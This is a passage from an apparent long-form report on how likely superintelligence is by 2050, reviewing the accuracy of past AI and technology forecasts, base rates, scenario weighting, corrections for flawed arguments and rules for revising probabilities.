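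Growing compute keeps the loop going in many cases where it would otherwise fade. Evidence that r is a little below 1 would therefore not justify ruling out superintelligence by 2050, but it would make the forecast depend much more on chips and money.

The loop also widens the range of dates because progress tends to be faster after coding is automated early than after it is automated late. In the December 2025 simulations, runs that automated coding by 2027 were about twice as likely as other runs to have a loop as strong as the one in the *AI 2027* model.

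The debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil matters less for forecasts of 2050 than for forecasts of 2029. Suppose superintelligence has a 65% chance of arriving by 2050 if no intelligence explosion happens in the next three years. Someone who gives such an explosion a 15% chance would then put superintelligence by 2050 at 70%, and someone who gives it 55% would say 84%. To reach 95% by raising only this chance, a forecaster would have to be 86% sure of an explosion by 2029, which is hard to defend while the best evidence for one is a largely redacted study of a single company. A 2% chance of superintelligence by 2050 is just as hard to defend, since Erdil, the sceptic in the debate, gives at least a 10% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029.

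## How past forecasts of AI and technology have turned out

Near-certainty also depends on premise 5, that the grounds for the forecast are reliable enough to support a probability above 95%. One test of this is the accuracy of earlier forecasts. The best-known early predictions of AI gave dates that were much too soon, while most of the recent ones gave dates that were too late. Hardly anyone has checked the accuracy of forecasts made 24 years ahead.

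### Predictions that came too early

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. Neither prediction came close to being right. More than forty years after Simon's deadline, the best AI still can't do all office work, let alone all the work people can do.

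The roboticist Hans Moravec was more careful. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he estimated the brain's computing power, extended the long fall in the price of computing, and concluded that a supercomputer would match the brain by about 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. Supercomputers reached his figure well before 2010, but nobody had software that made them think like people. Moravec had forecast the input correctly, and the ability did not follow on its own. Anyone who extrapolates compute today runs the same risk. (He also expected robots with human intelligence to be common by the late 2030s, so that part of his forecast is still open.)

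A forecast can also come out nearly right for bad reasons. Fisher and Severini recount that the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling of coal output, extended the pattern to technology and then to thought, and in 1909 predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. If superintelligence arrives in 2030, Adams will have missed by only five years, even though coal output is no basis for forecasting AI. People who expect growth to level off have also been wrong. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72%, though he offered the figure only as an illustration. In the United States, internet use is now around 92% and still rising.

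The famous failed predictions about AI are a biased sample, because people who expect AI soon are more likely to announce it. Donald Michie's 1970s survey of computer scientists included about ten times as many people as made the public predictions that survive from before 1980. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2014, and the survey answers suggest that most of these scientists did not expect it to.

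Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, counting Michie's survey as one. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years away. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, which people still cite as proof that expertise is worthless for predicting AI. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agree that it was an error. Their public dataset did not record who was an expert. The cluster at 15 to 25 years is still a reason for caution, because that is a comfortable distance for a guess and 2050 is 24 years away.

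### Forecasts made decades ahead

A few researchers have checked old technology forecasts. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared forecasts across many fields. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed a list of innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) checked forecasts from the 1990s for the year 2020. It also describes a small study by Parente and Anderson-Parente of predictions about mental health care.

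| Checked by | Forecasts | Years ahead | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Dates of technological events | 1–10 | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dates of technological events | 11 or more | 14% |
| Albright | 100 innovations | Up to 33 | Under 50% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 scenarios | 30 | 72% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | 20–30 | 76% |

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from how the two studies defined a correct forecast. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen near the predicted date, within 30% of the forecast's length. A forecast made today for 2040 would pass only if the event came between about 2036 and 2044. Kott and Perconti required only that the technology exist by the deadline, anywhere in the world, even as a tested prototype. A forecast of superintelligence by 2050 also has a deadline and no earliest date,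 so 14% is much too low a success rate to apply to it. Fye and colleagues also excluded forecasts more than 20 years ahead as outliers.

The 76% overstates the forecasters' accuracy, however. Kott and Perconti took their 81 statements from five publications, one of them a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army then judged the statements, with four to ten of them assessing each one. Before the judging, Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to assess and removed the caveats from the rest, so that "possible, if research succeeds" became a flat prediction. The result therefore cannot show whether the original forecasters were overconfident. The study also does not count the technologies that nobody predicted, which Kott and Perconti regard as a profound limitation.

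The mental health study is too small to be strong evidence. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least 13 of 18 right about one time in twenty.

Kahn and Wiener's list comes closer to a test of confidence, because they called all 100 innovations "very likely" by the end of the twentieth century. Albright's panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those about computers and communications. Kott and Perconti found a similar split, with an average score of 0.87 for technologies that handle information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns and armour. Albright attributes the difference to computers already getting steadily cheaper and better in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow. This supports forecasting AI from measured trends, but it gives less support for inferring superintelligence from those trends.

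None of these forecasters gave a probability, but those studied in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) did. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries and groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered similar questions, and 40 about border changes. Within 25 years, 5 of the 42 possible nuclear declarations had happened, and 9 of the 40 borders had changed.

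Errors grew as the forecasts reached further ahead. Specialists in nuclear proliferation still did clearly better than other forecasters on nuclear weapons. They also beat a rule based on the true frequency of declarations of nuclear weapons, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists in border conflicts had no such advantage on borders. The specialists were well calibrated, with probabilities typically within four or five percentage points of how often the events happened. But 65% of all answers were zero, mostly on questions about rare events, where a forecaster can be well calibrated without much skill. Tetlock and colleagues credit the good results to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

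They also found that most people who gave an event a 10% chance or more in the first five years raised that figure too little for longer periods. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 41%. The same mistake could lead someone to underestimate the chance of superintelligence by 2050, or to overestimate it if they make the mistake about the chance of a lasting halt.

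In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser reviewed studies of past forecasts and concluded that it is difficult to learn much from them. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. For example, it is unclear whether a program that passed IQ tests but could do nothing else would fulfill a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Forecasters seldom had much reason to be accurate, since nobody planned to check. Few studies compare the forecasts with those of a simple rule, so a high score may only mean that the questions were easy. Muehlhauser also commissioned *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which checked at least 400 more forecasts, and found its results hard to learn from as well.

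For premise 5, the worst gap is that forecasters rarely wrote down how sure they were. In 20 independent forecasts of events 25 years away, each made with 95% confidence, a well-calibrated forecaster would expect one miss, and a forecaster who is right 80% of the time would expect four. Telling the two apart reliably would take dozens of forecasts and 25 years. No such record exists for technology, so anyone who is 95% sure of superintelligence by 2050 has to rely on the strength of the argument itself.

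### Forecasts that came too late

Recent forecasts of AI have mostly erred in the opposite direction, by underestimating progress. Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these answers with the forecasts. Four of the questions were about AI, three on benchmark scores and one on a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Across these four questions, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcome that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%.

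Superforecasters and experts were most surprised when AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for a 2.3% forecast is 3.8, compared with 0.7 for a 50% forecast.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 30 to 60 times as much as the machines actually did. So although they underestimated AI progress, they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

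Todd scored forecasts from the 18 months before October 2026, many from the LEAP panel, which Todd had joined. The table also includes the panel's median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of hard programming problems. That median comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

| Measure | Who forecast it | Forecast | What happened |
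|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Median expert | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
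| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The median researcher in the 2024 survey expected AI to take about 30 years to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, but it took 21 months. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted it in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

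Todd blames his own misses mainly on often forecasting progress about halfway between the old trend and the faster one that had begun in 2024. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, but it did. He had also misread benchmark scores. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so an AI that has gone from 2% to 4% may later go from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, rather than to 12%.

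Some things moved faster than expected, but Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. According to Todd, when company leaders promised something within six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

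Forecasters who follow AI closely have also been much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about a benchmark of machine-learning research. They overestimated one coding benchmark (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and underestimated a cybersecurity one (62% forecast, 82% actual). Their largest error was on the revenue of three AI companies. They forecast $16 billion and it reached $30.4 billion, partly because the survey had shown them an out-of-date starting figure. The half who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

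Older forecasts also had mixed results. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) looked at 69 questions with clear answers and found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in compute and in the number of research papers. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the AI researchers' forecasts for 32 milestones in the 2016 survey "just right" overall. The claim that everyone always underestimates AI is therefore too strong, even for the past ten years.

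### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it gave dates and numbers month by month. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, estimated that the measurable parts were happening at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They got 75% by averaging over individual predictions instead of categories, and 84% by taking the median prediction, but they trust those methods less. With more data, they estimated about 75% in July, and Lifland and colleagues estimated 70% to 90% in August.

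Results varied widely across the measures behind that single figure. AI companies' revenue grew faster than in the scenario. *AI 2027* had the largest company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd. Scores on a coding benchmark barely changed in the months when the scenario had them rising from 72% to 85%. For time horizons, the result depends on which curve is used for comparison. AI was advancing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but at 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error.

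Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but the grades are still impressive for AI 2027, a scenario that many readers took for science fiction. It was also to be expected that progress would fall somewhat behind the scenario, which was faster than its writers' median forecasts. Counting from its publication in April 2025, the events it placed at the end of 2027 would come in mid-2029 at 65% of its pace and in spring 2028 at 90%, a difference that hardly matters for a forecast about 2050.

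The grades so far cover only the scenario's pace in 2025 and 2026, which is evidence about benchmarks, money and compute. Its boldest claims, about the jump from automated research to superintelligence, take up most of its 2027 and have not been graded yet.

### Ranges that were too narrow

In late 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website to make 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. For most of them, he asked for a range that readers were 90% sure would contain the answer. In one forecast, readers estimated what share of the human competitors the best AI would beat in a well-known programming contest. A range of 0% to 100% would have been certain to contain the answer, but many readers gave ranges so narrow and so far apart that no single answer falls inside more than half of them.

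Carlini (2025) could therefore show overconfidence before knowing any of the outcomes. On this question, at least half of the readers' 90% ranges will miss the answer whatever it turns out to be, although only about one in ten should. Carlini saw the same overconfidence throughout the survey, among both people who expected AI to put everyone out of work and people who expected it to come to nothing. A few readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. OpenAI reached the top of that range in October 2025, well before the first deadline.

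Professional forecasters might do better than the blog readers who answered Carlini's 30 questions. But his result doesn't depend on how fast AI progressed, and it counts equally against readers who expected very fast progress and those who expected very slow progress.

### What the record means for 2050

Ranges that are too narrow distort the probability for 2050 even when the median is right. Suppose a forecaster's median for superintelligence is the end of 2032, and she gives a 10% chance that it comes after 2040. If her probabilities follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of years from now, she is 98% sure of superintelligence by 2050. But if her 90% ranges, like those on Carlini's programming question, would contain the answer at most half the time, she has to make the curve about 2.4 times as wide to correct for that. With the same median, her probability for 2050 falls to about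 80%.

The same correction changes a confident sceptic's forecast just as much. Someone with a median of 2086, who gives a 10% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2056, would give less than a 5% chance by 2050 before the correction. Widening the curve by the same amount raises that to 24%. A practised forecaster would probably need a smaller correction, but nobody has measured how much smaller for a deadline 24 years away.

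AI has beaten most of the recent forecasts, but the record gives little support for moving every date earlier in response. Fye and colleagues found that technology forecasts were about equally likely to put an event too early as too late. Forecasters may also have already corrected their errors. Todd says he had fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved, so anyone who moves his dates again now may be correcting for an error he no longer makes. The case for an earlier date is stronger for forecasters who haven't changed their methods, such as those still averaging in the slower trend from before 2024.

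Todd's misses are also not fully independent. Better scores in mathematics and coding, longer time horizons and higher revenue all followed from the same burst of progress since 2024, so the misses in the table are closer to one large surprise than to half a dozen separate ones. They cover only 18 months, a sixteenth of the time left before 2050.

The 2022 tournament offers one direct test of whether accuracy over a few years shows whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the questions settled so far and how high they put the long-term risks to humanity. More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

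## How to set and revise a probability when trends may break

A forecaster who widens her ranges still has to choose a probability for superintelligence by 2050, and she has no record of similar forecasts to check it against. She can build the number in steps, so that others can see which judgments it depends on and substitute their own. In the steps below, she starts from a base rate, weighs a few scenarios, allows for a mistake in her reasoning, and revises the result as news comes in. The scenario weights and the probabilities that go with them are illustrations.

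### Starting from a base rate

A base rate is how often something happens in similar cases. Nobody has built AGI, so it has no direct base rate. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person hears how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet, but nothing about what AI can do. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI by some later date, where AGI means programs that do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost.

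Davidson treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, so every failure lowers the estimate a little. The simplest version is a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It gives any new project a 50% chance of success in its first year, and would have given AGI a 91% chance within ten years of 1956. Davidson replaces the 50% with a much smaller chance, 1/N. After n years of failure, the chance of success next year is then 1/(N + n), and the chance of success within the next T years is

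T/(N + n + T − 1)

Davidson's central choice for N is 300. By the end of 2026 there have been 70 years of failure, so the chance for 2027 is 1 in 370 and the chance by the end of 2050 is 24/393, or about 6%.

| Chance in the first year of research | Chance of AGI by 2050, after 70 years without it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 300 | 6% |
| 1 in 100 | 12% |
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 25% |

Davidson chose N by looking at other ambitious projects, including 11 major advances in science and technology that took a median of 75 years. He considers all these comparisons weak and favours a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Laplace's rule gives almost the same answer as Gott's rule for the age of trends. Under Gott's rule, a 70-year wait would have a 26% chance of ending within another 24 years.

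Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the compute used for the largest AI system, rather than as a calendar year. These inputs have grown quickly, so a few recent years contain many trials. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 rises from 4% with calendar years to 8% with research work and 15% with compute. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives his combined estimate for AGI by 2050 as about 11%.

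With N at 300, the 70 years of failure lower the chance of AGI within the next 24 years only from 7.4%, the figure at the start of research, to 6.1% today. The failures alone therefore can't justify a 2% chance of AGI by 2050. Under Davidson's method, that estimate would require N to be about 1,100, which amounts to believing in 1956 that AGI would probably take more than a thousand years.

The person in isolation knows nothing about how close AI has come to AGI, which Davidson lists as one of the method's main weaknesses. Any high forecast has to rest almost entirely on that missing evidence. In odds, 6% is about 1 to 15 and 75% is 3 to 1, which is 46 times higher. Raising the forecast from 6% to 75% is therefore justified only if AI as good as today's is 46 times as likely in a world where superintelligence arrives by 2050 as in one where it doesn't. That seems reasonable, because we would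 not expect software to prove famous conjectures in 2026 if AGI were centuries away.

Reaching 95% from the same starting point requires a ratio of about 290. This is much harder to justify, because AI could make exactly the progress it has made so far and then stall or be banned before reaching superintelligence by 2050. If AI would be this good by 2026 in just one in a hundred of the worlds without superintelligence by 2050, the ratio can't exceed 100 and the forecast can't exceed 87%. Superintelligence is also harder to build than AGI, so its base rate should be a bit lower than 6%.

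### Weighing scenarios

Nobody can measure that ratio directly. It is easier to describe a few ways the next 24 years could go, judge how likely each is, and judge the chance of superintelligence in each.

| Scenario | Weight | Chance of superintelligence by 2050 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress continues at about today's pace, including on work that is hard to check | 0.50 | 97% | 48.5% |
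| Progress slows after 2030, as spending and compute stop multiplying | 0.35 | 70% | 24.5% |
| Progress stalls for lack of new ideas, or people halt it | 0.15 | 15% | 2.3% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 75% |

The scenarios must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility. Each chance in the table assumes its scenario is true. A forecaster who doubts that AI will learn management or research taste should therefore lower the weight on continued progress and leave the 97% unchanged. Otherwise, she counts the same doubt twice. The 15% is above zero because someone might find the missing idea, or governments might lift a ban. Davidson's 6% to 12% is a reasonable starting point for a search that needs a new idea, and the search is further along now than in 1956.

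Someone more optimistic might use weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, which give 86%. Someone more pessimistic might use 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, which give 62%. The three forecasters differ only in how likely they think each scenario is.

In the table, moving ten percentage points of weight from continued progress to slower progress lowers the total by less than three points, while moving them to a stall or halt lowers it by eight. Whether anything could stop progress for decades therefore matters about three times as much as whether progress will slow. The weight of 0.15 on a stall or halt may be too low, since a lasting halt with a 0.5% chance of beginning each year would have an 11% chance of beginning by 2050.

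With these chances, a forecaster can reach 95% only by giving continued progress at least 93% of the weight and a stall or halt almost none. She can't get near 2% with any weights, because even a stall or halt leaves a 15% chance. To defend a confident "no", she would have to argue that another 24 years of progress at today's pace would not produce superintelligence, or that a stall or halt is almost certain and would almost certainly last.

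Many sceptics hold neither of those views. Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the usual claims about imminent superintelligence combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go. A sceptic who accepts the direction and disputes only the speed would put most of their probability on the scenario of slower progress, which here has a 70% chance of superintelligence by 2050. Doubt about speed is therefore a good reason to reject a forecast of superintelligence by 2027, but a much weaker reason to reject one for 2050.

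### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Even a careful forecast may rest on an argument that is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem for very unlikely disasters, such as the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. If a safety report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, that is the risk only if the report's argument is sound. With X for the event and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

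P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument also lowers a very high probability. The table applies the formula to a confident "yes" and a confident "no", assuming in both cases that the forecaster would fall back on 50% if her argument were flawed.

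| Trust in the argument | Argument gives 98% | Argument gives 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 2% |
| 94% | 95% | 5% |
| 85% | 91% | 9% |
| 70% | 84% | 16% |

A forecaster whose argument gives 98% needs about 94% trust in that argument to stay at 95% or above. Someone whose argument gives 2% needs the same trust to stay at 5% or below.

Ord and colleagues judge how much to trust an argument by dividing it into a theory, a model and calculations. The theory might be that more compute and better methods lead to superintelligence. The model would be a way of turning that into dates, such as counting doublings of the time horizon. If the theory has a 95% chance of being adequate, the model a 90% chance given the theory, and the calculations a 99% chance of being correct, the whole argument deserves 85% trust. The argument's probability of 98% then falls to 91%.

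Possible errors in the calculations are a reason to trust a forecast less. Ord and colleagues cite a study in which about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. Research on AI timelines has contained similar mistakes, including the spreadsheet error behind the claim that experts predict AI no better than amateurs, and the error in the time-horizon curve published with *AI 2027*.

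However, the theory and the model only have to be adequate for their purpose, and a distant deadline makes that easier. Newtonian mechanics is wrong in detail but good enough for most engineering. Similarly, a model that predicts superintelligence in 2035 and is off by five years is still good enough to forecast whether it will arrive by 2050.

A second argument would help if it were independent of the first. If each had a 15% chance of being flawed, there would be only about a 2% chance that both were. But most arguments for superintelligence by 2050 depend on the same trends, and often on data from the same few companies, so one flaw could undermine several of them.

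The choice of fallback also matters. A sceptic who falls back on the 6% base rate needs only 25% trust in her argument to stay at 5%. But the base rate leaves out everything people have learned about AI since 1956, and that evidence would still count if her argument were flawed. A believer makes the opposite mistake if she falls back on a 90% figure that relies on the same trends as the argument that failed.

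The correction is much smaller for forecasts closer to 50%. With 85% trust and a 50% fallback, the 75% forecast from the scenario table falls to 71%. The chance of no superintelligence by 2050 rises from 25% to 29%, compared with a rise from 2% to 9% for the forecaster who began at 98%.

### Revising the forecast

After news arrives, the scenario weights should change in proportion to how likely that news was under each scenario. Suppose that a further large speed-up in AI progress next year has a 30% chance in the scenario where progress continues and a 10% chance in each of the other two. With the original weights, its overall chance is 20%. If it happens, the weight on continued progress rises from 0.50 to 0.75 and the forecast rises from 75% to 86%. If it doesn't, the forecast falls to 73%.

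The average of those two results, weighted by their chances, is the original 75%. This holds for any consistent forecast, because the changes a forecaster expects must cancel out. If she thinks she will probably be at 86% a year from now, and sees no offsetting chance of a fall, she already has a reason to be at 86% today.

The rule allows rises and falls to differ in frequency. In the example, a small fall is four times as likely as a large rise. But the rule requires the forecaster to lower the probability slightly when nothing happens, which is easy to forget because a quarter without dramatic news doesn't prompt anyone to publish an update.

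Time passing without superintelligence is also evidence. Suppose superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2036 if progress continues, 20% if it slows, and 3% if it stalls or people halt it. A forecaster who reaches 2037 without superintelligence should lower her probability for 2050 from 75% to 53%. Writing down the 53% now would make it harder for her to dismiss that evidence in 2037.

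The total movement in a forecast should also be limited. Between now and the question's resolution, the squares of the forecaster's revisions should add up on average to p(1 − p), the same quantity that sets the best possible Brier score. For a forecast of 75%, that is about 0.19. A change of ten percentage points adds 0.01, so 19 such changes add up to the expected total. Someone whose probability for 2050 swings by ten points every month is almost certainly overreacting, because by the summer of 2028 she will have reached the total expected over 24 years.

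These rules were hard to follow after METR's report on Anthropic. Tadepalli calls people's updates after the report "suspiciously asymmetric" and mentions people who posted that the results had made them feel physically ill. Evidence for slower progress also appeared in those weeks, such as Google DeepMind's recovery and OpenAI's survey of its researchers. A forecaster who moves her dates a year earlier because of METR's report but doesn't change them in response to the other evidence is weighing the evidence unevenly.

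Mowshowitz had offered a more charitable explanation four days earlier. He thinks many people were making an update they should have made already, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster pace for months and a report from inside Anthropic was likely to confirm it. That would explain why so many moved in the same direction at once, but it would also mean they had broken the rule earlier by waiting for news they could have predicted. Mowshowitz adds that some people are now overreacting, so the two critics disagree less than it first appears.

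A run of revisions in one direction proves little by itself. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier three times in 2026. In spring, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported only slightly earlier dates. The large change came in November, after METR's report. If each revision were equally likely to be earlier or later, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time. Over a longer period, the forecasts have moved both ways. Ord notes in the Forethought essay that Kokotajlo's dates in early 2026 were later than his dates in 2023.

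It is better to judge revisions by whether each one matches what the evidence is about than to count them. Davidson went through METR's report one link of the feedback loop at a time. He concluded that more capable AI adds much more research labour than he had thought. He changed his mind only slightly about whether extra labour speeds up research when compute is fixed, because a twofold speed-up rules out only a compute bottleneck that appears almost immediately. The report doesn't cover bans or recessions, so it gives no reason to lower their probability.

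### Observations that would change the weights

Deciding in advance which news would matter makes it harder to explain that news away. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set explicit triggers for reassessing their plans. They suggest two that should make people rethink long timelines: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. By August, Claude was leading more than a quarter of research and development at Anthropic, so at least one company could reach the second trigger soon.

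The table adds other observations, any of which could come by the end of 2028.

| Observation | Scenario that should gain weight |
|---|---|
| AI completes software projects of several weeks without help | Continued progress |
| AI does most of the research at several leading companies, and their models keep improving faster | Continued progress |
| AI's time horizon on messy office work grows as fast as its time horizon on tests | Continued progress |
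| Hyperscalers' spending stays flat for two years | Slower progress |
| AI does nearly all AI research, but its models improve no faster than before | Slower progress or a stall |
| Compute grows tenfold and AI gets no better at work that requires judgment | A stall |
| The United States and China agree on limits to AI training that each can verify | A halt |

Naam made an early attempt to measure one of these by comparing test scores with work inside OpenAI and Google. The result favours slower progress or a stall, but a few more quarters of data would be far more informative.

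Some impressive news should hardly change the weights. AI will probably solve more famous mathematical problems under all three scenarios, since it can already do so and mathematicians can check the results. Another saturated benchmark would also be unsurprising. Some advances in AI's abilities could alarm governments and so increase the weight on a halt.

### Whether the numbers are too unreliable to use

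In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor say policymakers shouldn't rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Such an estimate could come from counting similar past events, from a theory, or from experts' judgment, but they argue that none of these can produce a number that ought to persuade a sceptic. There are no similar past events to count, and attaching a percentage to speculation can make it look like a measurement. They don't object to forecasting in general.

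Much of this also applies to superintelligence by 2050. Davidson's base rate runs from 2% to 12% depending on which past projects seem comparable, nobody has a tested theory of how AI becomes superintelligent, and no expert has a record of accurate 24-year forecasts. But forecasters have more evidence to work with on AI progress than on extinction, because researchers can measure AI abilities, spending and compute as they grow and can check many of the intermediate predictions within months.

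Policymakers also can't avoid the question by refusing to use numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Its engineers had given warnings, though they too had no large statistical trials to draw on. The essay argues that people who manage risks often have to use rough, disputed probabilities based on experts' qualitative judgment, because doing nothing is also a choice. A government that makes no plans for superintelligence is acting as if the probability were low, and that assumption is no more reliable than an explicit estimate.

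If the probabilities are too unreliable to justify restricting AI, they are also too unreliable to show that restrictions are unnecessary. AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* rejects the idea that policymakers can give some risks low priority by classing them as "speculative". Speculation is a matter of degree, and the evidence about AI's progress is far stronger than when Davidson published his base rates in 2021.

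As a compromise, a forecaster could give a range of probabilities, such as "between 55% and 90%", and refuse to name a point inside it. In *Arguing against having probabilistic beliefs about events which are unprecedented*, one commenter suggests that the range should widen steadily as an event becomes less like anything that has happened before. People have shown that they can forecast with some precision in some fields, but it is unclear how far this ability extends to superintelligence.

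A range is enough for many decisions. A government that would fund safety research at either 55% or 90% doesn't need to know which is right. But a range can't settle a decision that depends on whether the probability is above or below 70% if it includes both possibilities, and it can't be graded with the usual scoring rules. The range from 62% to 86% in the scenario example is a reasonable compromise, because anyone can see which weights produce each end and can still ask the forecaster for a single best estimate.

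Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore a good reason to ignore the difference between 75% and 78%, but not to treat the probability of superintelligence by 2050 as negligible. *What will be left for us to work on?*, since published on their website, argues that people should take self-improving AI seriously, but that no breakthrough in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Someone could accept this view of how quickly AI changes the economy and still give superintelligence by 2050 a high probability.

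### Reporting a range and planning for it

Ord argues in the Forethought essay that forecasters should report a broad distribution instead of one year. Most people treat a named year as a deadline after which they can complain that the prediction failed, though academics may hope they will understand it as a median. Ord expects this to happen to *AI 2027*, because so many news outlets presented its illustrative scenario as a firm prediction. He considers an 80% interval a decent way to express which dates a forecaster finds credible.

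For 2050, a forecaster could report her probability, the range that other reasonable weights would give, her definition of superintelligence and whether the forecast is conditional on no slowdown. With the figures above, she would report an unconditional probability of about 75%, with a range of 62% to 86%.

Ord warns policymakers against choosing whichever date they prefer from a wide range. He compares those who do to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't because the experts also consider it credible that it won't erupt. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is no better, because it will probably last until superintelligence is very close, and by then only hasty and blunt responses will be possible.

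Planning for an early arrival means doing more now than its probability alone would suggest, because people are least prepared for it. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little of this. He suspects people who already work on AI safety may do too much, to the point of betting on an early date. Mowshowitz says a good plan must not assume that superintelligence will arrive after 2027, but must still work if it does. He has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027.

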